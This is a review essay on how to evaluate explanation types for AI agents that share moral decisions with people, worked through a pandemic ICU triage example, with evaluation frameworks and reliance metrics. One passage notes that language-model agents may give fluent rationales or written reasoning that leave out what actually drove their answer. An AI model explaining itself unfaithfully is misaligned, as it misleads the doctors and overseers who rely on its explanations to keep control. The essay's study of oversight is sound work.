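# Evaluating explanation types for AI agents that share moral decisions with people

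## The question and the ideas it rests on

When a person and an AI agent share a task, the person often needs to know why the agent decided as it did. An AI agent here means software, sometimes inside a robot, that takes in a situation and then gives advice or acts. Explainable AI is the research field that builds and tests explanations for such systems. It has produced several types of explanation, which can show how sure the agent is, which facts weighed in its decision, or why it passed over an alternative. People now share decisions with agents in hospitals, fire brigades and armed forces, where a bad decision may hurt someone or treat them unfairly. There is little evidence on explanations in those settings. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, noted that researchers had evaluated various types of explanation, "but not yet in a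 situated morally salient task".

That is one sentence in the background of a paper on a slightly different topic, and its only reference is a 2017 paper on how to evaluate interpretable machine learning. It is an informed judgement by people who work in the area, who did not search the literature systematically. But four years later, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) made nearly the same complaint in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, writing that research on whether explanations work was still lacking in realistic teaming scenarios.

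### Three conditions for a test

The 2021 sentence runs together three conditions, and a study can easily meet one and fail another.

**Moral salience.** The decisions in the task have to bear on people's welfare, rights or values, which some researchers call being "morally sensitive". Since most decisions affect somebody's welfare a little, the term needs a threshold. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) sets one: the moral side of the situation must matter enough to call for moral deliberation instead of routine decision-making. On that reading, salience depends more on the circumstances of a decision than on the profession in which it is made. The 2021 study put participants in charge of triage, the sorting of patients by the care they will get, in a simulated hospital during a pandemic. Sending someone with mild symptoms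 home while beds are empty raises no dilemma there, but assigning the last intensive care bed does, as does taking too long, because patients get worse while they wait.

Participants need a **situated task**, which they carry out in a realistic setting and see develop. This rules out having them read a story about a person and a machine and then rate it. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), who ran a second study with the triage simulation, argue that an interactive task suits the study of human control better than asking people to judge a narrative. It also puts participants under time pressure when they read explanations, because the triage queue grows while they read, whereas someone reading a written case can take as long as they like. A situated task need not be real, and Van den Bosch and colleagues do not claim that their simulation validly represents pandemic triage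 in a hospital.

The study has to test at least two explanation types against each other and hold the rest of the set-up fixed. The 2021 sentence only implies this with the phrase "various types", but without such a comparison researchers can't tell which explanation to build. If a study only shows that people do better with an explanation than without one, any extra information might have had the same effect. The 2021 triage study doesn't meet this requirement, because the mix of explanation types its participants saw changed whenever the division of work between person and agent changed. The firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues did vary the explanation separately, while every participant worked through the same two simulated tasks.

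### Teams, and why someone has to understand the agent

Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, defines human-agent teaming as at least one person and one AI agent working towards a common goal. Teamwork differs from ordinary interaction, on this account, because the members depend on each other. The running example is a firefighting robot, which is a tool while a firefighter steers it by remote control but becomes closer to a teammate once it moves through the building by itself. The firefighters then depend on it to enter places too dangerous for them, and it depends on them to decide which victims can be rescued.

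Leaving that last decision with people is a moral choice as well as a practical one, and the idea behind it comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics worried that if a machine selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, there might be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful death. Campaigners and governments responded by demanding "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but they had no detailed theory of what that required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and both the triage and the firefighting researchers build on it.

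Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is also their own. Someone with a phobia may see excellent reasons to go outside and still be unable to act on them, so the process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's, so the process is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions.

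The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the outcome. One of their illustrations is an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking therefore concerns what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different, and a record without errors does not show that a system meets the condition.

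The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but think the commanders are responsible for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition, even though people in the organisation have all the necessary knowledge between them. Putting a person "in the loop" is not enough either, because an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has very little control.

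Explanations bear most directly on the tracing condition, because they can give a user the understanding it requires. They cannot make a system track the right reasons, but they can expose a failure to do so. For example, a picture that marked the snow as the deciding region would have exposed the wolf classifier's failure. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the framework deliberately leaves open how much understanding is enough. Perhaps a user needs to know only how the system typically behaves, or perhaps they need to grasp its inner logic. Much of the disagreement about explanation types is about which of these a user needs, since some types convey typical behaviour and others convey the logic.

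Meaningful human control is necessary for good conduct but does not guarantee it. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has the weapon under meaningful human control, and is culpable because of that control. Kozlovski adds that the relevant reasons, when people weigh them against each other, may not single out one best option, which matters for triage. When they don't, even an accurate explanation cannot show that the agent's choice was the correct one.

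### Three ways to divide the decisions

A team design pattern is a reusable description of who decides, who advises and who may override. The 2021 triage study used three, and an explanation has to do quite different things in each.

With *advice* (which the researchers call data-driven decision support), the person makes every decision. The agent estimates a patient's chance of survival under each kind of care and recommends one, and the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. The agent needs no model of moral values. The danger is that the advice influences the doctor without the doctor noticing. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias), and an explanation is supposed to give them something to check.

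With *dynamic task allocation*, the agent keeps the routine decisions and passes the morally salient ones to the person, who can change the allocation at any time. If two patients need intensive care and one bed is left, the agent hands both cases to the doctor and carries on with the rest of the queue. The agent has to recognise moral decisions but does not have to resolve them, which van der Waa and colleagues argue takes a less sophisticated model of values. The doctor needs explanations of why the agent kept a case or passed it on, and of what it intends to do with the cases it kept. If the agent fails to recognise a moral decision, it will make that decision itself. The doctor can catch the mistake only if the explanation is accurate and there is time to read it.

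With *supervised autonomy*, the agent makes all the decisions, following values that the person stated beforehand. The person watches, may ask for explanations, and can correct the values before the next round. The pattern suits work where events move too fast for human decisions, such as missile defence, or where communication keeps failing, such as underground search and rescue. Explanations can only help the person instruct the agent better for the next round, because the person cannot stop a decision in the current one.

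Van der Waa and colleagues used reasoning to match explanation types to these patterns. They thought that an adviser could use all the types they considered, that a question with two possible answers ("why did this patient come to me?") called for a contrast, and that a supervisor with only seconds available needed something quick to read. These were sensible design choices made before the study, not findings from it.

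### One patient, four explanations

The agents for dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy in that study followed a rule simple enough to work out by hand. (The advising agent worked differently, from the choices of ten people without medical expertise.) Severe symptoms score 3, average symptoms 2 and mild symptoms 1. Before working with these agents, each participant answered four questions about whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect a patient's priority, and in which direction. For every preference stated, the agent adds 0.25 if the patient fits it and subtracts 0.25 if the patient does not. An answer of "no priority" adds nothing. So:

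Score = symptoms + 0.25 × (preferences met − preferences not met)

A score of 2.5 or more means intensive care, a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 means a bed on the ward, and a lower score means going home.

Suppose a doctor gives priority to patients under 60, to people in medical professions and to people with children, and states no preference about gender. A 45-year-old nurse with two children arrives with average symptoms. The nurse meets all three preferences, scores 2 + 0.75 = 2.75, and goes to intensive care. Other patients with exactly the same symptoms fare differently:

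| Patient with average symptoms | Score | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all three preferences | 2.75 | Intensive care |
| Meets two, fails one | 2.25 | Ward |
| Meets one, fails two | 1.75 | Ward |
| Fails all three | 1.25 | Home |

For patients with average symptoms, then, social facts alone can decide between intensive care and being sent home. A patient with severe symptoms who meets none of the three preferences scores 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and goes to the ward, while the less sick nurse gets the intensive care bed. The agent is following the doctor's stated values exactly, but a doctor who ticked three boxes on a questionnaire may well not have foreseen this result. The four explanations below are based on the rule and illustrate what the agent could offer the doctor at this point. The figures in the confidence explanation are invented.

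A **confidence explanation** answers the question *should I rely on this decision?* It might read, "Doctors kept the agent's assignment for 16 of the last 20 patients with a score like this one." The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the agent when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The scoring rule contains no probabilities, so any statement of confidence has to come from a record of past cases. Van der Waa and colleagues would ideally have the agent present those cases, but because reviewing them takes time, they allow a minimal version that gives only the number it got right. In a moral task, "right" could mean that the patient survived, that the decision complied with the guidelines, or that doctors agreed with it, and each meaning could produce a different number.

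A **feature attribution** might read: "Average symptoms 2.00; under 60, +0.25; medical profession, +0.25; has children, +0.25; gender, 0." It shows what went into the decision. A doctor can learn from it that family situation counts, and can object. Because the rule is a plain sum, these numbers are exact. For a complex model they are estimates, and van der Waa and colleagues list known problems with them: users interpret them differently, and they can be unreliable, misleading or even manipulated. Feature attributions also don't explain why a factor should matter at all. Even the exact numbers can mislead in this case. Symptoms make up nearly three quarters of the nurse's score, so a hurried doctor could conclude that medical need decided the assignment, when symptoms alone would have put the nurse on the ward.

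A **contrastive explanation** might read: "Intensive care and not the ward, because this patient is under 60, works in a medical profession and has children. A patient who differed on any one of these would go to the ward." It answers *why this and not that?* and shows how small a change would have altered the outcome, which the attribution obscured. Its content depends on the alternative chosen. Reversing one factor is enough to send the patient to the ward, but all three must be reversed to send the patient home. It also matters whether one imagines changing the patient or the doctor's priorities. If the nurse had no children, the score would be 2.25 and the nurse would go to the ward. If the doctor had answered "no priority" on family situation, the score would be 2.50 and the nurse would keep the intensive care bed. Van der Waa and colleagues see the choice of contrast as the main obstacle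 to this type of explanation. They consider it workable where there are only two options, where the contrast never changes, or where the person has time to name it.

A **consequence explanation** might read: "Intensive care: the patient will probably recover, but this is the last bed, and the next patient with severe symptoms will have to go to the ward. Ward: the patient may get worse, and the bed stays free." It describes what may happen if the doctor accepts the agent's decision and what may happen if the doctor overrules it. None of this comes from the score, which does not account for later arrivals, so the other explanations could be accurate and still omit what the doctor most needs to weigh. A consequence explanation can also be a good forecast without showing how the agent decided. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed this type in their discussion but did not test it. They proposed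 it mainly as a way to show people the delayed effects of their own instructions to an agent. Verhagen and colleagues later used it in the sense given here, listing possible good and bad consequences for each option.

These explanations answer four different questions, so which one is best depends on what the doctor is trying to do. If a second patient also scores 2.75 and only one bed is left, the agent for dynamic task allocation passes both patients to the doctor, while the autonomous agent gives the bed to whichever patient comes first. If asked why it chose the nurse over the other patient, the autonomous agent could truthfully answer "the nurse came first", which explains how it made the decision but gives no moral reason for it.

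### Explanations in free text

Anyone can recompute the triage rule's score and check whether an explanation is true to it. Researchers use the word *fidelity* for the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. Fidelity is much harder to check in agents built on large language models, which usually explain themselves in free text. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a fluent rationale may make people more willing to accept a recommendation without faithfully identifying its basis. Even the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out can omit factors that influenced its answer.

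In moral decisions, as Mirsky and colleagues observe, people can legitimately rank values differently, so a person and an agent can disagree without either having made an error. Better fidelity would not remove this complication. An agent that combines several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. In the triage rule, those priorities are visible as three additions of 0.25.

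Free text can also mix explanation types. A language model can put a confidence level, a list of factors, a contrast and a forecast into a single paragraph, and a study that only compares such paragraphs with no explanation cannot show which of these made the difference. Verhagen concludes that researchers still do not clearly understand what agents should disclose to keep people in meaningful control at different levels of autonomy. In the doctor's case, a well-written paragraph about the nurse could mention the symptoms, the age and the profession, leave out the children, and read just as convincingly. The doctor could not learn from it that a childless colleague of the same age, with the same symptoms, would have gone to the ward.

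## What existing evaluation frameworks measure and what they miss

Researchers who want to know which explanation would best serve the triage doctor can start from several published frameworks, which set out what to measure and with whom. These frameworks were designed for explainable AI in general, not moral decisions, but many of their measures still apply to triage. Appropriate reliance applies least well, because computing it requires knowing when the agent was right.

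### Who takes part, and in what task

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use. Van der Waa and colleagues cited it for their remark about the missing tests, and it still influences current taxonomies, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026).

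At the *application-grounded* level, domain experts work on the real task or a shortened version of it, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Researchers judge an explanation by how it affects the experts' results, for instance whether they find more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations written by people an important baseline, so a triage study might compare the agent's explanation with one from a colleague.

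*Human-grounded* evaluation tests explanations on laypeople, using simplified versions of the real task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the agent's output from an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to be different (counterfactual simulation). For the nurse in the triage example, the counterfactual question has a definite answer. A participant could get every such question right without having any opinion on whether parenthood should count in triage. The test is still valid because it checks whether people understand the agent, and it works equally well for good and bad decisions.

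In *functionally grounded* evaluation, researchers calculate a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as how few factors it contains, instead of testing it with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this suits methods that human experiments have already validated, methods that are still immature, and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. The last of these could easily apply to triage with real patients, but a proxy that nobody has validated on moral decisions is a poor substitute for a human experiment.

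### From satisfaction to performance

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) assumes that good explanations satisfy users and improve their *mental model*, meaning their understanding of how the system works, and that a better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. It proposes measures for each of these steps.

For the first link, independent researchers use a checklist to judge an explanation in advance, and people who have used the system complete a satisfaction scale. Users rate statements about whether the explanation seems complete, for example, or lets them judge when to trust the system. To test whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate both. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not a statistically significant one by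 the usual threshold. The bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the scale would detect a problem in a fluent, accurate explanation that leaves out one decisive factor, such as the nurse's children.

Testing users' mental models takes harder tasks, such as predicting what the system will do, looking for faults in an explanation of it, or drawing a diagram of how it works. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method because different methods can give different results. They cite one study in which people who drew adequate diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even wrong understanding of it. They still expect understanding and performance to go together, but say researchers should test this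 assumption.

They recommend measuring trust repeatedly during a task because it changes with experience. Their performance measures cover how well the task is done, how well the user predicts what the machine will do, and how well the person and machine work together. One measure of this joint work is *correctability*, which is how easily a user can bring the machine's outputs into line with the facts or with the user's own judgement of what they should be. Comparing outputs with the user's judgement doesn't require a correct answer, so this part of the measure is unusually well suited to moral tasks.

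### A questionnaire and a list of properties

The System Causability Scale is much quicker to use. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, modelled it on a well-known usability questionnaire. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum divided by 50, so it runs from 0.2 to 1. In shortened form, the statements are:

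1. The data included all relevant causal factors.
2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work.
3. I could change the level of detail.
4. I needed no support to understand them.
5. They helped me to understand causality.
6. I could use them with what I already knew.
7. I found no inconsistencies between them.
8. Most people would learn to understand them quickly.
9. I needed no further references, such as guidelines.
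10. I received them in a timely and efficient manner.

The 2019 paper illustrates the scale with one doctor, who gave a score of 0.86 to a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease. This example shows little beyond how to fill in the form. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) adapted the scale, dropping the eighth statement and rewording three others based on expert ratings.

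Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, took the opposite approach and concentrated on what researchers can measure without users. They gathered twelve properties of a good explanation from the literature:

| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Content | Correctness (fidelity to the model); completeness (how much of the model's behaviour it covers); consistency (same input, same explanation); continuity (similar inputs, similar explanations); contrastivity (answers "why not?" or "what if?"); covariate complexity (how understandable the factors and their interactions are) |
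| Presentation | Compactness (size); composition (format and organisation); confidence (whether it includes probability information, and how accurate that is) |
| User | Context (relevance to the user's needs); coherence (agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs); controllability (whether the user can influence it) |

This list is awkward for comparing explanation types. Contrast and confidence appear on it as qualities that any explanation can have to some degree, so confidence explanations and contrastive explanations each lose marks for lacking the other's quality, even though either may be just what the doctor needs at that moment. Nauta and colleagues also define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour, which excludes consequence explanations because they are forecasts about the hospital. Fairness, safety and ethical decision making are out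 of scope too, which is fair for a review of that size, but people who borrow the list should remember that limit.

Later work has mostly extended these lists or shifted the emphasis towards behaviour. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) sorts the metrics in the literature into 41 groups and finds no consensus on when to use each. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes a 30-component taxonomy drawn from 73 user studies. The taxonomy's three headings are an explanation's quality in context, its contribution to the interaction, and its contribution to what the person and AI achieve together. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) reports an argument for judging human-AI teams by their performance, because neither users' opinions nor their mental models predict well whether explanations help the team.

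Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers often declare an explanation successful because users rated it highly, without testing whether it achieved its purpose. They particularly criticize applying Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without a grounding in survey design. For teams, they propose measuring completed work, conflicts between teammates and time taken. These measures improve on ratings, but a triage team that treats more patients with fewer conflicts might still be treating the wrong ones first.

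### Appropriate reliance in numbers

Reliance is the measure closest to the purpose of an explanation in a shared decision, because it concerns what the person does with the agent's advice. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a doctor and an advising agent choose between intensive care and the ward for 100 patients. There are enough beds for everyone, and the later course of each illness shows who needed intensive care.

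| | Agent right (80 patients) | Agent wrong (20 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows | 72: appropriate | 12: over-reliance |
| Doctor overrides | 8: under-reliance | 8: appropriate |

Researchers compute several rates from such a table:

- Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the doctor followed: 12 / 20 = 60%.
- Under-reliance is the share of right advice that the doctor overrode: 8 / 80 = 10%.
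- Appropriate reliance overall is (72 + 8) / 100 = 80%. With only two options, this is also the accuracy of the final decisions. With three, the doctor could override a wrong recommendation and still choose wrongly.
- Agreement is the share of all advice that the doctor followed: (72 + 12) / 100 = 84%.

The overall figure does not show how often doctors follow the agent when it is wrong. A doctor who always followed the agent would also score 80% on appropriate reliance, with an over-reliance rate of 100%.

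The table also leaves out what the doctor would have done alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them people decided first, saw the advice, and then decided again. This allows two further rates, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out as formulas:

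Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong at first, the agent was right, and the person ended up right ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the agent was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right at first, the agent was wrong, and the person stayed right ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the agent was wrong

Suppose the doctor was initially wrong about 20 of the 80 patients on whom the agent was right, and switched to the agent's answer for 12 of them. Relative AI reliance is then 12 / 20 = 60%. Among the 20 patients on whom the agent was wrong, the doctor was initially right about 10 and kept that decision for 8, so relative self-reliance is 8 / 10 = 80%. The over-reliance rate of 60% now looks less alarming, because in 10 of the 12 cases it counts, the doctor had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. In only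 2 did the doctor abandon a correct decision after seeing the agent's advice.

Researchers can use these rates to compare explanation types. If feature attributions raise relative AI reliance and contrastive explanations raise relative self-reliance, a hospital can choose between them according to which mistakes it more wants to avoid. But every rate except agreement requires knowing whether the AI's advice was correct, and the two relative rates also require knowing whether the doctor's first judgement was correct. Trust calibration, the match between a person's trust and the agent's actual performance, also requires knowing whether the agent's advice was correct.

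### Two patients and one bed

Suppose the nurse and a 38-year-old paramedic with a child both score 2.75 under the triage rule, and only one intensive care bed is left. An advising agent recommends the nurse, but the doctor gives the bed to the paramedic. To enter this decision in the table, a researcher has to say whether the agent was right.

Outcomes don't settle who should have gotten the intensive care bed. The hospital will learn how the paramedic fared in intensive care and how the nurse fared on the ward, but never how each would have fared in the other's place. Even knowing this might not help, because if each would live with the bed and die without it, either choice saves one person and loses the other.

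A guideline could serve as the answer key if doctors accepted it. According to *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions*, early international guidelines for COVID-19 triage relied strongly on maximising benefit, a principle that doesn't help when two patients would benefit equally. Dutch intensive care physicians had a national guideline for requests to admit a patient to a full unit, but in the survey *Rationing in the intensive care unit in case of full bed occupancy*, their answers to scenarios complied with it only 50.0% of the time. Some didn't know the guideline, which training could address. Others rejected its basic approach, so a researcher who marked their decisions as errors would be taking a side in a moral dispute.

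Expert opinion could be the standard instead. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions for intensive care unit*, nine physicians judged 40 written cases that an algorithm had sorted into four priority classes. When beds were available, they considered intensive care appropriate in about 95% of their judgements on the two middle classes. When only one bed was left, they would have given it to the patient in 61.2% of judgements on the second class and 45.2% on the third. The shortage turned near consensus on these classes into a nearly even split, though some of that split reflects differences between the cases within a class rather than disagreement between physicians.

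People also disagree about the principles themselves. In *Triage and Allocation of Neurocritical Care Resources During the COVID 19 Pandemic*, a national survey, 61% of respondents thought "youngest first" should weigh heavily, and 50% thought the same of being a health care worker. Being a health care worker added 0.25 to the nurse's score, but half the respondents did not say it should weigh heavily.

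Taking the majority view as correct would fill in the table but count every minority position as an error. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared human and model choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. On average, 17.31% of human responses went against the majority, a figure that includes many pairs in which the patients differed in only one respect. They argue that a model should represent the whole distribution of morally plausible judgements, including disagreement and indecision. That standard is sensible for a model that answers many such questions, but a researcher can't use it to determine whether this doctor was right to override the agent on this occasion.

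The remaining possible standard is the doctor's own stated values. But by following them exactly, the agent sent a patient with severe symptoms to the ward and gave intensive care to a nurse who was less sick. A doctor who is appalled by this and overrules the agent contradicts their own questionnaire answers. Measured against the stated values, the agent was right and the override counts as under-reliance, even though it may be the better moral decision and the one an explanation should most encourage.

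A researcher can call some triage answers wrong without much controversy, such as when the agent miscounts a patient's children, misapplies the rule or sends someone home while beds are empty. The reliance table works for those cases, but not for the decisions that make the task morally salient. A study that reports one reliance figure for the whole task either leaves out these harder decisions or scores them with an answer key that informed participants may reject. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied these metrics where the truth is fixed and people simply accept or reject the advice. The problem is more in how people use the metrics than in the metrics themselves, which work as designed.

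### Responsibility, persuasion, other people and time

The frameworks themselves do not fully measure responsibility. Holzinger and colleagues argue for explainable AI partly because medical professionals must take responsibility for decisions made with AI, but none of their ten statements mentions it. Hoffman and colleagues begin with decision makers who must justify results to shareholders and regulators, but offer no measure of whether users can do so. Their mental-model tasks test the user's understanding of the system, which is only half of the tracing condition. A doctor could predict the agent perfectly and still believe that the software company is responsible for the result. Van der Waa and colleagues have proposed measures of meaningful human control that come closer to measuring responsibility.

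**Understanding and persuasion.** The frameworks distinguish understanding from persuasion better than their reputation suggests. Forward simulation tests understanding whether or not the participant likes the decision. Nauta and colleagues insist on separating correctness from coherence, because an explanation can be plausible and false. One of their examples is images that highlight the regions an image classifier supposedly relied on. These can closely resemble the output of a simple edge detector, which has nothing to do with the classifier, and a viewer who sees the outline of a bird may accept it as the reason the classifier labelled the image "bird". Only the System Causability Scale is fully open to the criticism that it confuses persuasion with understanding, since a user who had merely been persuaded would agree that the explanations "helped me to understand causality".

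Reliance rates can reveal persuasion when a decision has a right answer. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This gain may not reflect better judgement, because participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the explanations' effect on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. If advice is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will improve the overall score. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) similarly reports that explanations with examples made people better at adopting correct advice and worse at resisting incorrect advice. The decision about the last bed has no right answer to score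 against, so a researcher has only the agreement rate, which an explanation that manipulates the doctor can raise as much as one that informs the doctor.

Researchers can make some progress without an answer key. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Each person saw three AI advisers. One matched both the decision that the person's values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. When choosing which adviser to ask, participants picked the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, more often than either of the others, although it recommended the opposite of what their values favoured. People can therefore respond differently to a decision and to the reasons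 for it, and a study can record both responses. The method has the same weakness as the triage questionnaire, though, because Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from a 21-item survey of general values, not from what participants would actually have done.

Satisfaction, trust and mental models are all measured on users, so they leave out other people whom the decision may harm, such as the patient who loses the bed. Nauta and colleagues' list of properties has the same gap. They mention that explanations should also serve policy makers and customers, but only as further readers of explanations. Hoffman and colleagues' questionnaires also cover only users. Their framework can include other people through the goals of the task, such as saving victims in an emergency rescue, but counting the victims saved doesn't measure whether the team chose fairly between them. Doshi-Velez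 and Kim's three levels of evaluation do take other people into account, because their measures of success include reduced discrimination, which affects people outside the team. They also mention a hospital ethicist, who may care less about how the model works than about whether decisions are made ethically.

The charge that existing frameworks ignore the time people have to read explanations is the weakest one. Doshi-Velez and Kim list time constraints, such as those on a bedside decision, among the factors that should shape an evaluation, and they suggest testing which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. Hoffman and colleagues include response speed. Gyevnar and Towers recommend recording the time taken, but warn that it is noisy and may not reflect effectiveness. A narrower gap remains in checking whether people read explanations before deciding. The tenth statement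 of the System Causability Scale is about whether explanations arrived in time, but they can arrive in time while the doctor is busy with another patient. The score can therefore be high even if the doctor never opened an explanation before deciding, and researchers need a log of what people read and when to rule that out. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group that considers human control meaningful only if people can make informed choices in time to influence the system, a standard by which an unread explanation contributes nothing.

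### Goals that nobody can fully write down

Doshi-Velez and Kim can answer the complaint about the missing answer key because their argument starts from that problem. In their view, a system needs to explain itself when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. They distinguish this from uncertainty. A patient's chance of survival may be uncertain, but a hospital can estimate a range and reason with it. More data will not settle whether parenthood should count towards getting a bed. Ethics is one of their examples of incompleteness. A person's notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode fully, and a system may contain biases that nobody thought to look for. Another example is a trade-off between goals that people may have to settle case by case. If a hospital could write down everything it wanted from triage, it could check the agent against that list and would need explanations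 much less.

A study that scores explanations by accuracy when doctors must allocate the last bed assumes that the case has an agreed right answer, but the explanations were needed because it doesn't. The 2017 framework by Doshi-Velez and Kim does not require this assumption. Its application-grounded level allows for studies in which doctors work through a realistic triage task with too few beds and too little time, and Doshi-Velez and Kim say explicitly that the type of evaluation should match the claim. Someone who tests an explanation on laypeople sorting film reviews and then recommends it for hospitals has ignored that advice.

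An application-grounded test still needs a measure of success in the task, and Doshi-Velez and Kim leave that choice to the application. "Less discrimination" works as a measure where people agree on what counts as discrimination. For example, researchers could check, for each explanation type, whether doctors give intensive care equally often to men and women with the same symptoms. They can't do the same for parents and childless patients until someone has decided whether favouring parents is a bias or a legitimate priority, a question that experiments on explanations can't settle.

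Hoffman and colleagues run into the same limit when they separate a measurement from the threshold for judging it good or bad. A success rate of 90% would be worrying for a surgeon who operates on carpal tunnel syndrome and miraculous for a spinal surgeon. They write that such thresholds "come from policy". Before a triage study begins, someone with the authority to set policy, perhaps a hospital's ethics committee, would also have to say which decisions count as wrong, which are open to reasonable disagreement, and what a doctor should be able to explain after making a decision that is open to disagreement.

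## How often explanations are tested with people, and why moral tasks are rarer

Most research on explainable AI doesn't test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count the exceptions. They found 18,254 papers on explainability from the past decade, of which 253 used terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate an explanation. They reviewed those 253 and found that 128 included some kind of human study, or 0.7% of all 18,254 papers. The real share is almost certainly higher, though still small.

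### How the count works

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints. They counted a paper in the total if its title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" within a word of "AI" or "machine learning". They counted it in the smaller set if it also had a word for a person ("human", "user", "end-user") just before a word for a test, such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".

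Three people scored each of the 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found no human evaluation in 109 of the other 237, despite the vocabulary in their abstracts. Some of the 109 presented a method as explainable by design. Others compared explanations with labels people had supplied earlier, without showing the explanations to anyone.

A keyword search like this can easily miss human studies. "Study" and "participants" were not among the search terms, so an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 60 participants" could fail the second filter. Suh and colleagues also excluded workshop papers and papers in other languages, and nobody checked the 18,001 papers that the second filter removed. The search would have missed the 2021 triage study, leaving it out of even the 18,254 papers, because its abstract mentions explanations several times but never uses "XAI" or "explainable".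 The study's keywords include "explainable AI" and "human study", but the search did not cover keywords.

Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include a human test. That is a fair defence of their main point, but the 128 studies they found vary in quality. Thirteen don't report how many people took part. Many used college students, and several had only two or three domain experts. Many asked participants little more than whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no, or which of two was better when one was obviously bad. So although there are probably more than 128 human studies, the number of informative ones is probably lower than that.

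### Other counts

The share rises quickly when reviewers start from a narrower set of papers. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked only at explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Nauta and colleagues also focused on major AI conferences, but in earlier years. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* covers a single medical specialty and counts "reader studies", in which clinicians or other readers assess cases or the model's outputs.

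| Review | Starting set | Share with human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with explainability terms in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 machine learning conference papers, 2023–2024 | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | About 300 AI conference papers, 2014–2020 | About 20% |
| *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* | 61 dental imaging papers | 26% |

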